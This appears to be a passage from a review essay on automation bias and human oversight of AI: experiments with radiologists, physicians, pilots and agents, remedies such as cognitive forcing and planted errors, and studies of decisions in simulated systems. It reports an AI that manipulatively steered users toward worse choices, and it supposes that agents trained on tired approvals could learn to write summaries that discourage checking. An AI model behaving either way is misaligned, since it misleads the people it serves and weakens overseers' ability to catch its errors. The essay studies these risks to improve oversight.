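| What the aid did | Events | Right with the aid | Right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a false prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

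Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a false prompt, students followed it 65% of the time, although their instruments contradicted it. For events without a prompt, any response counted as correct, even pressing the wrong button, so the 3% may understate how often the unaided students made errors.

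The students with the aid still did better overall, by five events in 100. Each event the aid handled properly added about 0.13 correct responses, and each one it got wrong removed about 0.52. At those rates, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on more than about 20% of events, compared with 12% in the experiment. This assumes that the students would have kept using it in the same way and that all errors matter equally. Even so, it shows that an aid can help in some conditions and do harm in others even if people's behaviour doesn't change.

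The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, so overconfidence in it does not explain their errors. But those who felt that it let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, so people can apparently know that a machine is fallible and still leave the job to it.

Students who take part for course credit may try less hard than people whose lives depend on the instruments. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials with pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose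 a fire.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Reading a mammogram takes judgement, and radiologists have no source that is guaranteed to be right. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to give 50 mammograms a standard score for how suspicious they looked. The radiologists also saw a score that they believed came from a new AI system. This score was correct for the first ten mammograms, which built up the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

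| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists still gave the wrong score more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If these rates apply to the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group scored about 62% of them correctly and the very experienced group about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have given the correct score for 70%.

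There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated and erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* adds that the researchers acknowledged never having the radiologists read without the AI. Without that baseline, the harm from wrong suggestions can't be separated from the benefit of right ones. If the inexperienced readers would have scored 50% alone, then wrong suggestions lowered their score by 30 points and right ones raised it by 30, and the fall of 60 points combines both effects.

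A smaller study that Sánchez reviews did include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while the researchers tracked their eyes. Among the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the median reader found 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. This is another example of the error of omission, this time in professional readers, though the researchers had chosen an unusually large number of cases on which the AI failed.

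### Averages across many experiments

Experiments that plant errors are designed to find harm, so a fairer picture also needs experiments in which the AI can help. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

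The group's automated and self-updating successor, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), reaches the same two conclusions with more data:

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The units are standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, +0.53 means the average person with an AI does better than about 70% of people without one. The more recent figures are based on 1,955 results for the comparison with people alone but only 171 for the comparison with the better of the two, because few experimenters also tested the AI alone. The loss may not have grown since 2024, because the margin of error for the newer figure runs from −0.52 to −0.18.

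The comparison relevant to oversight is between a person working with AI and the AI alone. A council that already has good software needs to know what its officer adds, and comparing her with an officer who has no software would not show this. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which summarises the 2024 results, reports that the combination typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, and better than either alone when the person was. Losses were greater in decision tasks, while combinations gained in tasks such as writing. The summary also reports that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

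Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular pairing. Some of the variation may come from whether people could learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalysed the experiments from the 2024 paper and found that most had never told participants whether their decisions were right. Those that did had somewhat better results. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with gains when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they did not. These are comparisons between different studies, and the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly. If the pattern holds, quick feedback gives the people operating the barrier an advantage over officials choosing a sea wall.

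### When a reliable system gets worse

An overseer is supposed to help when conditions change and the software does not. *Confirmation bias* mentions a 2021 study in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks, when tested on cases unlike the AI's training data. But the participants did not see a system they had come to rely on get worse.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students listen to recorded heart sounds and classify each as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third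 ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that the system was malfunctioning.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. From the second block on, they did better than the AI, so they were catching some of its errors. But they did worse than people who judged the same sounds without the AI. Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, and their performance on these unaided classifications did not fall significantly.

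The scores also show that participants overrode the AI too often when it was mostly right and not often enough when it was wrong. This can be inferred because there were only two possible answers. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so an accuracy of 58% means that participants rejected 58% of the recommendations and accepted 42%. In the first block, someone who copied the AI would have scored 90%. Participants scored 81%, so they must have rejected at least one in ten of its correct recommendations, or as many as one in five if they always caught its single error.

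Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

A simple calculation may explain this. Suppose a physician is right about 75% of the sounds on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She will disagree with an AI that is right 90% of the time on about three of every ten recordings. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, she will disagree on between four and five, and at 50%, on five. An increase from three disagreements to five is easy to miss or to attribute to a run of difficult recordings. The change becomes plain only in the last block, with seven or eight disagreements, and by then she has disagreed with a supposedly 96% accurate system more than a dozen times.

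She may also have drawn the wrong conclusion from those disagreements. Participants became less confident in their own unaided classifications, although these had not become noticeably less accurate. Their trust in the AI fell more slowly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though it was always wrong by the end. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to doubt their own judgment before doubting the AI.

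### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Schlicker and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, one of several proposed remedies for over-reliance, by making half of the participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. The researchers expected this to help people reject bad recommendations, but it did not. In the last block, participants who answered first scored 52%, about chance, while those who saw the recommendation first scored 65%. The initial answers of those who answered first were correct more than 52% of the time, but they dropped some of their correct answers after seeing the recommendation.

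The evidence is too weak to conclude that cognitive forcing does harm. Each group had 24 people whose scores varied widely, and the 12.5-point gap has a standard error of about seven, so chance could explain it. The difference in how the two groups changed over the four blocks was statistically significant, but only modestly. The trial is evidence against the idea that people will stand by an independent judgement simply because they have made one.

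The trial has several other weaknesses. Over a third of the participants were students, although experience made no difference to the results. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue might have lowered the later scores, but it should have lowered unaided accuracy too. In the last block the AI was always wrong and the pictures did not match the sounds, so the researchers cannot say which mattered more. They also write that each block contained the same ten trials, although they had initially selected 40 recordings. If participants did hear the same sounds again, they had an extra chance to notice the AI contradicting itself, which makes it more surprising that so few did.

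Real software would probably not collapse within 40 cases. The researchers point out that a slower or intermittent decline might be harder to spot, and a working physician is also tired and busy. But she can examine the patient, and she may later learn whether the diagnosis was right. The trial procedure included no such feedback. At the barrier, the nearest equivalent to a trial participant would be an officer who compares forecasts with the gauge all winter but never sees the morning's water level.

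### Wrong advice from a machine or from a person

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained to use AI would still follow its advice when it was wrong. In the summer of 2025, they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

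Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 20 points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the drop in score on those cases was probably about twice as large. The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

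As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It shows only that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to over-reliance.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a more basic objection, that any wrong information would have had this effect. A physician may also misdiagnose a patient after reading a false statement in a textbook or hearing one from a senior colleague. If so, the harm reported as automation bias was the effect of bad advice, whatever its source.

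To decide between these explanations, an experimenter would give one group the flawed recommendations labeled as an AI's, and another group the same text labeled as an experienced physician's. A third group would diagnose the cases without recommendations. If the first two groups did equally badly, and both did worse than the third, the critics would be right. If people followed more errors when the text was labeled as an AI's, some of the over-reliance would be specific to machines.

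In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested how advice affects physicians' diagnoses from chest X-rays. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine eight cases each, with written advice that was wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants were told it came from an AI. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Whether the advice was labeled as human or AI made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases that came with inaccurate advice.

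Sánchez cites another experiment with physicians in which wrong advice did similar damage whether it seemed to come from an AI or a human expert. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Nicolas Spatola, who has run his own experiments on the question, writes that human expertise still influences people's decisions more than algorithmic expertise does. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures.

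The critics are probably right that a single piece of bad advice misleads people no more when it is attributed to software rather than a colleague. But these experiments did not test the complacency that can develop over months of good service, because the physicians had never used the adviser before. The duty officer has watched the software get hundreds of tides right, and few human colleagues answer every question, every night, without tiring. A better test would give two groups the same long run of correct advice followed by the same error, and tell one group that the advice came from a machine and the other that it came from a person. The critics' argument also changes little for the council, because the low streets can still flood if the software misleads the officer, even if a bad colleague would have been just as misleading.

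### Rejecting good advice

The opposite error is to ignore a system that is right. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for a reluctance to use algorithms, following experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). People who had seen an algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

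This seems to conflict with the physicians' continued trust in an AI that was always wrong. One possible explanation is that Dietvorst and colleagues showed people how the forecasts had turned out, whereas the physicians had to work out for themselves that the AI was failing. People may lose trust in a system when they are shown its errors, but overlook errors they have to find themselves. An overseer who behaved this way would distrust the barrier software after one well-publicised false alarm but miss a slow decline in the accuracy of its forecasts.

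People's stated opinions of an algorithm are also a poor guide to how they use it. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but followed it just as often. A survey of their attitudes would have suggested an aversion to AI that did not appear in their diagnoses.

In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, and half the physicians had access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which suggests that the physicians with access did not benefit from much of the good advice it could give. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but they may also have asked the model poor questions. The trial did not measure which,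 and the two problems would need different remedies.

### Following advice selectively

Overseers may also follow advice only when it fits what they already believe. In a welfare office or a school, this could let prejudice influence when people override the advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence and tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022).

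Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. As with the chest X-rays, they were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people followed the advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned, and again the supposed source made no significant difference.

The selective pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which used 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination because of a Dutch scandal shortly before the experiment, in which an algorithm had helped to wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The evidence that officials in particular follow advice selectively is therefore weaker than the idea's popularity might suggest.

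If some of them do, their override rates would not show it. Suppose an official reviews the software's ranking of households for the buyout. She accepts it whenever it picks a street she already considers a nuisance, and overrides it in half of the other cases. The council would have to compare her decisions street by street and check them against each house's flood risk to see that her overrides had nothing to do with the software's errors.

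## Experiments on ways to keep overseers attentive

Comparing an official's overrides street by street would reveal a bad pattern only after she had made the decisions. Researchers have also tested ways to help overseers notice errors while they are deciding. Making overseers more suspicious may lead them to reject more good advice as well as more bad, so the arithmetic of overrides applies here too.

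### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing rests on the idea that people who have already worked out an answer will notice when the machine disagrees and wonder why. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested having people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, along with two milder methods, on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but in a quarter of cases it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

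Some participants answered first and could then revise their answer. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, and a third group had to wait 30 seconds for it. The three methods did not differ significantly, so the table pools them. It shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing methods |
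|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right (approximate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those questions. It did not improve the overall score, probably because people also rejected slightly more good advice. If forcing adds 19 points when the AI is wrong and loses five when it is right, it raises overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. With software that is wrong 5% of the time, it would lower accuracy by nearly four points. The five-point loss may be due to chance, but a council with good software should not assume that forcing does no harm.

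Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. People who liked or trusted the system less generally did better when it was wrong, so a council that let its officers choose their own screen might end up with the least safe one.

A larger experiment supports answering first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises a study by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help. Participants deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own. Even experienced physicians did so, particularly when the answer came with an explanation. However, deferring more can raise accuracy when the AI is usually right.

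*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a different kind of forcing, which required people to write a reply to a warning, and found no benefit. Its 150 participants chatted with an AI that tried to steer their choices, for example towards a hotel with a higher price and a lower rating. Without any warning, people followed the steering in 71.7% of decisions. The figure was 53.7% when a second program warned them at the moment of steering, and 63.0% when they also had to reply to the warning. The difference between the two warned groups could be due to chance, but a rough calculation, assuming 30 people in each, suggests that requiring a reply lowered the figure by one percentage point at most compared with the warning alone.

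This conflicts less with the earlier findings than it seems to, because replying to a warning does not give anyone an independent answer to compare with the machine's. The heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues is harder to reconcile, because physicians did answer first and gained nothing. Feedback probably does not explain the difference, since Buçinca and colleagues do not mention any in their procedure either. Expertise probably does not explain it either. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks like their own, which suggests that physicians would cope better than online volunteers.

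Two other explanations are more plausible. The physicians had been told that the AI was 96% accurate, which gave them a good reason to drop an answer it contradicted. The meals task was easier to check, because participants could look at the photograph again and see the ingredient the AI had missed, whereas looking again at a recording of a heart would not prove the AI wrong. An experiment could separate these explanations by independently varying the advertised accuracy and the ease of checking. If ease of checking matters most, forcing should help a duty officer who can read a gauge on the pier more than an official comparing sea walls.

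### Warnings about a single case

Forcing demands the same effort for every decision, though most recommendations from good software need little checking. Case-specific warnings direct attention to the doubtful recommendations. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one such warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, after an earlier study measuring how flawed recommendations mislead physicians. They gave six written cases to 72 physicians with AI training, along with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families.

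Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's earlier trial, flawed recommendations had lowered scores by about 14 points, so warnings might recover roughly half the loss, though the two trials are not directly comparable. If the true gain is near the bottom of the interval, it might not justify running three extra models for every case. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, because the same physicians saw both.

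The trial was probably a favourable test for the traffic light, because the errors were deliberate and the three checking models had no particular reason to share them. Mistakes a model makes by itself may be harder for other models to catch, because developers train their models on much of the same material.

Suppose that in past conditions the barrier software was wrong 5% of the time, and a similar light was green for 90% of its right recommendations and 10% of its wrong ones. A green light then meant a 0.6% chance of error. In a kind of storm missing from all the models' training data, the software is wrong 30% of the time. The checking models, which were trained on the same tides, give a green light to 90% of its recommendations whether they are right or wrong. A green light now means a 30% chance of error, but the officer still takes it to mean less than 1%. She might do better without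 the light, because she would have more reason to look at the gauge.

Averaging can also hide a low rating from the only model that has detected a problem. If two models rate a recommendation at 90 and the third rates it at 30, the average is a reassuring 70. The screen could show the lowest rating instead, but this would cause more false alarms. If all the models miss the same problem, only outside evidence, such as the gauge or a call from a ship, can reveal it.

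People may also obey a warning without understanding it. In *AI Watchdog*, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. The warnings changed people's choices but did not significantly change that share. Obeying is fine if the warning is right, but the officer now has a second machine to over-rely on. The program behind the warnings matched the intended classification 92% of the time when the researchers selected it, but only about 80% of the time in the experiment.

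A general warning that the software can err needs no checking model. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings made people less likely to take on an AI's bias when classifying images of fictitious tissue samples. But this warning does not show the officer which night to worry about, and she may stop noticing it if it appears every night.

### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

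An explanation should let the overseer judge whether the machine has good reasons. In the meals experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so participants could have noticed when one was missing. They still picked the right ingredient in only 8% of those cases. One version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure, but this made no significant difference.

Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing. In the skin study, they improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI argued persuasively for a wrong diagnosis, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu interprets this to mean that experts check an explanation against what they know, whereas novices may treat the explanation itself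 as evidence. *Who Does What?* cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate a language model's accuracy.

Explanations seem to help most when people can check them. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* gave people suggestions for finding the shortest path through a network or correcting a short text. Full explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. Partial explanations, meant to make people think harder, helped less than full ones but more than none. In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) found that explanations based on the features of a case reduced over-reliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. Anyone can check a suggested path by adding up the distances, but an official has no comparable way to check even a clear explanation of why an ice sheet will hold for fifty years.

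Another approach is for the system to give information without recommending an action. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, studied responses to mental health emergencies and found that people made less biased decisions when a biased AI described the situation than when it told them what to do. The barrier software could forecast that the tide will peak 20 centimetres above the safe level and leave the officer to decide about the gates. Zhang explored a related design for pilots diverting to another airport, in which the AI supported them throughout the decision but offered a recommendation only towards the end. Zhang's studies were mainly qualitative, so they are better evidence of what pilots find useful than of how many errors they would catch. Such designs leave more work to the overseer, which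 may be a problem when she has only minutes to act.

The effort needed to correct the machine matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort. If closing the gates takes one click when the officer agrees with the software and a two-page form when she disagrees, she has a reason to agree regardless of the tide.

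### Returning tasks to people and planting errors

Adaptive automation moves tasks between person and machine, either on a schedule or when the person's performance slips. It applies a version of Bainbridge's advice about regular manual control. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested both ways of switching in 1996, using the same kind of flight simulation as the early complacency experiments. Partway through, one group of volunteers took over the engine monitoring from the automated system for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been missing too many faults did so. After the automation resumed, both groups detected significantly more of its failures.

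The evidence for this remedy is better than for many others, because the experimenters measured how well participants detected failures after the automation had resumed. But each session lasted half an hour, so the experiments cannot show how often an officer would need a turn at the controls over several years. The council would also prefer to give her control on calm nights because mistakes do little harm then, but those nights would teach her little about surges.

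An organisation can also plant errors in the machine's output and see whether the overseer catches them. In airport security, software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes using missed test errors as a signal that someone needs a break, a different task or retraining. The paper cites earlier work on the method but does not test it.

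If the barrier software is wrong 1% of the time, an officer encounters about ten real errors in 1,000 tides, too few to measure how well she detects them. With 40 planted errors, the council could estimate a 60% detection rate to within about 15 percentage points. Planted errors would also make faults more common, which might keep her attentive. After all, volunteers in the early experiments watched much more closely when the automation's reliability varied.

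But planted errors may teach her to be too suspicious. With 40 of them, nearly 5% of the recommendations she sees are wrong. After one gauge reading, the recommendation would otherwise be wrong 11% of the time, but the planted errors raise that to 39%. If she responds to the higher figure, she will override more of the software's correct recommendations. The council also has to make sure that no planted instruction moves the real gates, and it can plant only the kinds of error someone has thought of.

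### How support affects the sense of responsibility

Designers can remove an overseer's worst options instead of trying to make her more attentive. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects her sense of responsibility. They had 274 people monitor an autonomous delivery drone in ten short videos. Each flight ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Everyone saw six actions, but a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the group. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how responsible they, the AI and its developer were, how much they themselves had caused what happened, and how well they understood it.

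People with only one selectable action felt less responsible than those in the other groups, and felt they had caused and understood less. Cutting the choices from six to two did not significantly change how responsible people felt. Ratings of the developer did not change either. According to the summary of results, neither did ratings of the AI, but the detailed analysis reports a difference between the groups with one and six actions.

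Restricting people's choices improved their decisions only when it left a single action. With two options, people still felt responsible, but they were not measurably more accurate than with six. This is a problem for a designer who wants both safety and a person who is accountable for the result, because the safest version in the experiment gave the person almost no role.

People who had a choice felt more responsible, although nothing they chose in the final flight could have prevented the crash. They may also have been thinking of earlier crashes. Even so, a designer could exploit the effect by giving the officer a second button that makes no difference. She would then feel responsible for a flood she could not stop, and would more willingly take the blame as a moral crumple zone. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. Their participants were not experienced overseers, and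 no real drone crashed, so professionals might judge their own responsibility differently.

### Overseeing agents that take many steps

An AI agent carries out a series of steps with little or no human direction. Suppose the town asks one to update its flood model, and the agent takes 200 steps to download tide records, rewrite code, run simulations and draft a new ranking. If each step has an independent 1% chance of an error, 87% of such jobs will contain at least one. An overseer who reads every step and catches 60% of the errors will still miss at least one in 55% of jobs.

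Some of these errors leave no visible sign. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or quietly defective. They often missed the quiet defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others misread evidence of it. In the town's model, a quiet defect might be a missing link between the substation and the pumps, because the program would still run without it.

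Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the skills it requires, much as Bainbridge argued about industrial plants. They also describe approval fatigue, in which people faced with one request after another stop reading what they approve. Their paper proposes remedies but reports no new experiments, and the evidence for individual proposals varies:

| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
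| Overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's | Tested on single decisions, with mixed results |
| Overseers answer questions such as what would change their mind | Argued for; a required written reply added nothing in *AI Watchdog* |
| The agent stops for approval only before consequential steps | Argued for |
| The agent presents related changes together for review | Argued for |
| Overseers rotate between tasks, or work without AI at times | Returning a task to people worked in a flight simulation |
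| Managers plant errors in the agent's work | Argued for, citing earlier uses |
| Software tracks whether reviews become faster and disagreements rarer | Argued for, citing studies of fatigue and time pressure |
| Software tracks whether overseers ask for more evidence when stakes rise | New and untested |
| Software tracks whether the agent's style changes as overseers tire | New and untested |
| Nobody oversees an agent if they benefit from approving its work | Argued for |

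Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies. They point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors do not depend on the overseer's judgement at the time, so these should keep working when she is tired. Forcing and explanations require her to think hard when she may be least able to. Scheduling therefore deserves more thorough testing, especially since most recent experiments have focused on what appears on the screen.

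Monitoring the overseer has drawbacks. Managers could use the records to judge her performance, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge is a form of workplace surveillance. Once she knows that the council measures how long she spends on each review, she can inflate the figure by leaving the window open while she does something else.

Poor oversight might also make the agents worse. Developers often train AI systems on human approval, and a tired overseer may approve whatever reads smoothly. An agent trained on those approvals could learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage checking. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop, and it gives a council a reason to audit approvals before anyone trains on them.

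One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine judge the pages it returns, while people using an agent must authorise actions in a plan already under way. The difference is real, but it does not show that overseers cannot learn. The evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite includes developers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, neither of which shows how well someone oversees an agent after a year of practice.

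## Experiments on decisions in interconnected systems

Most experiments on oversight give people separate cases, so a wrong answer about one X-ray does not affect the next. But when a council builds a sea wall, it changes the town behind it, and its next decision must account for that change. To study such decisions, psychologists ask people to run a simulated world, called a microworld, for several simulated years and deal with the results of their earlier choices.

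### Dörner's simulated towns

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner began this work in the 1970s. In an early study, twelve people took charge of Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa, and tried to improve life there. Most improved farming and medical care, and for a few years the inhabitants ate better and lived longer. But nobody had planned for the combined effect of these changes. The population then outgrew the food supply, and most participants ended up with a famine.

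In a larger study, published in 1983, Dörner and his colleagues had 48 people each spend ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a fictional small town that owned a watch factory. The mayors had almost dictatorial powers over taxes, housing and the factory. They could ask the experimenter about anything in the town, and a computer model with more than a thousand linked variables calculated the effects of their decisions. Some mayors left the town prosperous and others ruined it. The unsuccessful ones tended to deal with problems one at a time, taking up the latest complaint and dropping it for another when it proved difficult. The successful ones more often asked why something had happened and tested their guesses before relying on them.

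*How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?* (Grisogono, 2020) reviews the research that Dörner and others built on these studies. Most participants had some quick successes, but about 90% then drove their worlds into collapse or chronic failure as side effects piled up. They settled on an explanation early, defended their first plan against contrary evidence, treated symptoms, and blamed outside causes for the results.

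The other 10% worked out what was causing what and based their strategy on it. They treated surprises as information and kept questioning their own views. They also tolerated ambiguity better, which may be why they did not rush to an explanation. Their approach resembles an adaptive plan, except that they revised it as they went along instead of setting triggers in advance.

Researchers could raise or lower the 90% failure rate by changing the simulation, so it doesn't show how often real councils fail. Grisogono deliberately looked for research on problems that most people, but not all, fail to solve. Real councils also have staff, critics and more than a few hours to make decisions.

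People seem to recognise good decision-making even when they don't practise it. According to Grisogono, audiences shown the two lists of behaviours can easily pick the one that leads to success, yet 90% of them would behave like the unsuccessful group if put in charge. Dörner attributes this to people's need to feel certain and competent. Surprises and failed actions weaken both feelings, so people look for reassurance and avoid bad news. This leads to more failures, which weaken the feelings further. Training helps to some extent, but it takes a lot of practice and continuing support.

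Grisogono suggests that a future AI system could keep several explanations under consideration and point out when a decision-maker seems to be favouring evidence for one of them. It could also reduce anxiety, much as signposts and triggers do, by showing that someone is monitoring the warning signs and has a response ready. No such system existed at the time of the proposal, and officials reassured by it might stop checking the signposts themselves.

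### Delays and the beer game

The management scientist John Sterman studied delay in a much simpler system, the beer distribution game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they use their stock to fill incoming orders and order more from the next player up the chain. Goods take about four weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order costs $1. Only the retailer can see what customers want, and the players may not talk to each other.

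The only change is that customer orders rise from four cases a week to eight in the fifth week. Sterman (1989) analysed 11 teams, or 44 people. On average, the factory's orders rose from four cases a week to a peak of about 32, a rise of 28 cases compared with four at the shop. Stocks ran out, then piled up. The average team's costs were $2,028, about ten times the $204 that would have resulted from a computer using a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

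Sterman found that a rule of the same form described most of the players' orders well:

order = expected demand + a × (target stock − current stock − b × goods on order)

Here a is the share of the shortfall that a player tries to make up each week, and b is the share of the goods already on order that she takes into account. Players averaged about 0.26 for a and 0.34 for b, so they ignored roughly two-thirds of the goods already on order.

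Suppose a wholesaler is 20 cases short of her target and has already ordered the missing 20. If she counted all the cases on order, she would order only enough to meet expected demand. If she behaves like the average player, she ignores the delay and orders three or four extra cases that week, and about 12 over the four weeks before the goods arrive. She then has too much stock and cuts her orders sharply, which the distributor sees as a collapse in demand.

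Afterwards, most players thought customers' orders had fluctuated, and blamed those orders for swings the players had caused themselves. A council could make a similar mistake with the twelve-year dike works. The low streets would keep flooding during the works, and a council that did not take into account the project it had already paid for might commission a second one.

### Scenarios or forecasts

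Planners who favour scenarios hope that seeing several futures will make people less likely to settle on one explanation. For a long time, there was little evidence for this. Phadnis (2017) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgement, all with students. Two tested its effect on confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In three field studies, Phadnis found that professionals preferred more flexible investments after using scenarios. The dike that the council can raise later is a flexible investment in this sense. The preference for flexibility does not show that the investments turned out better.

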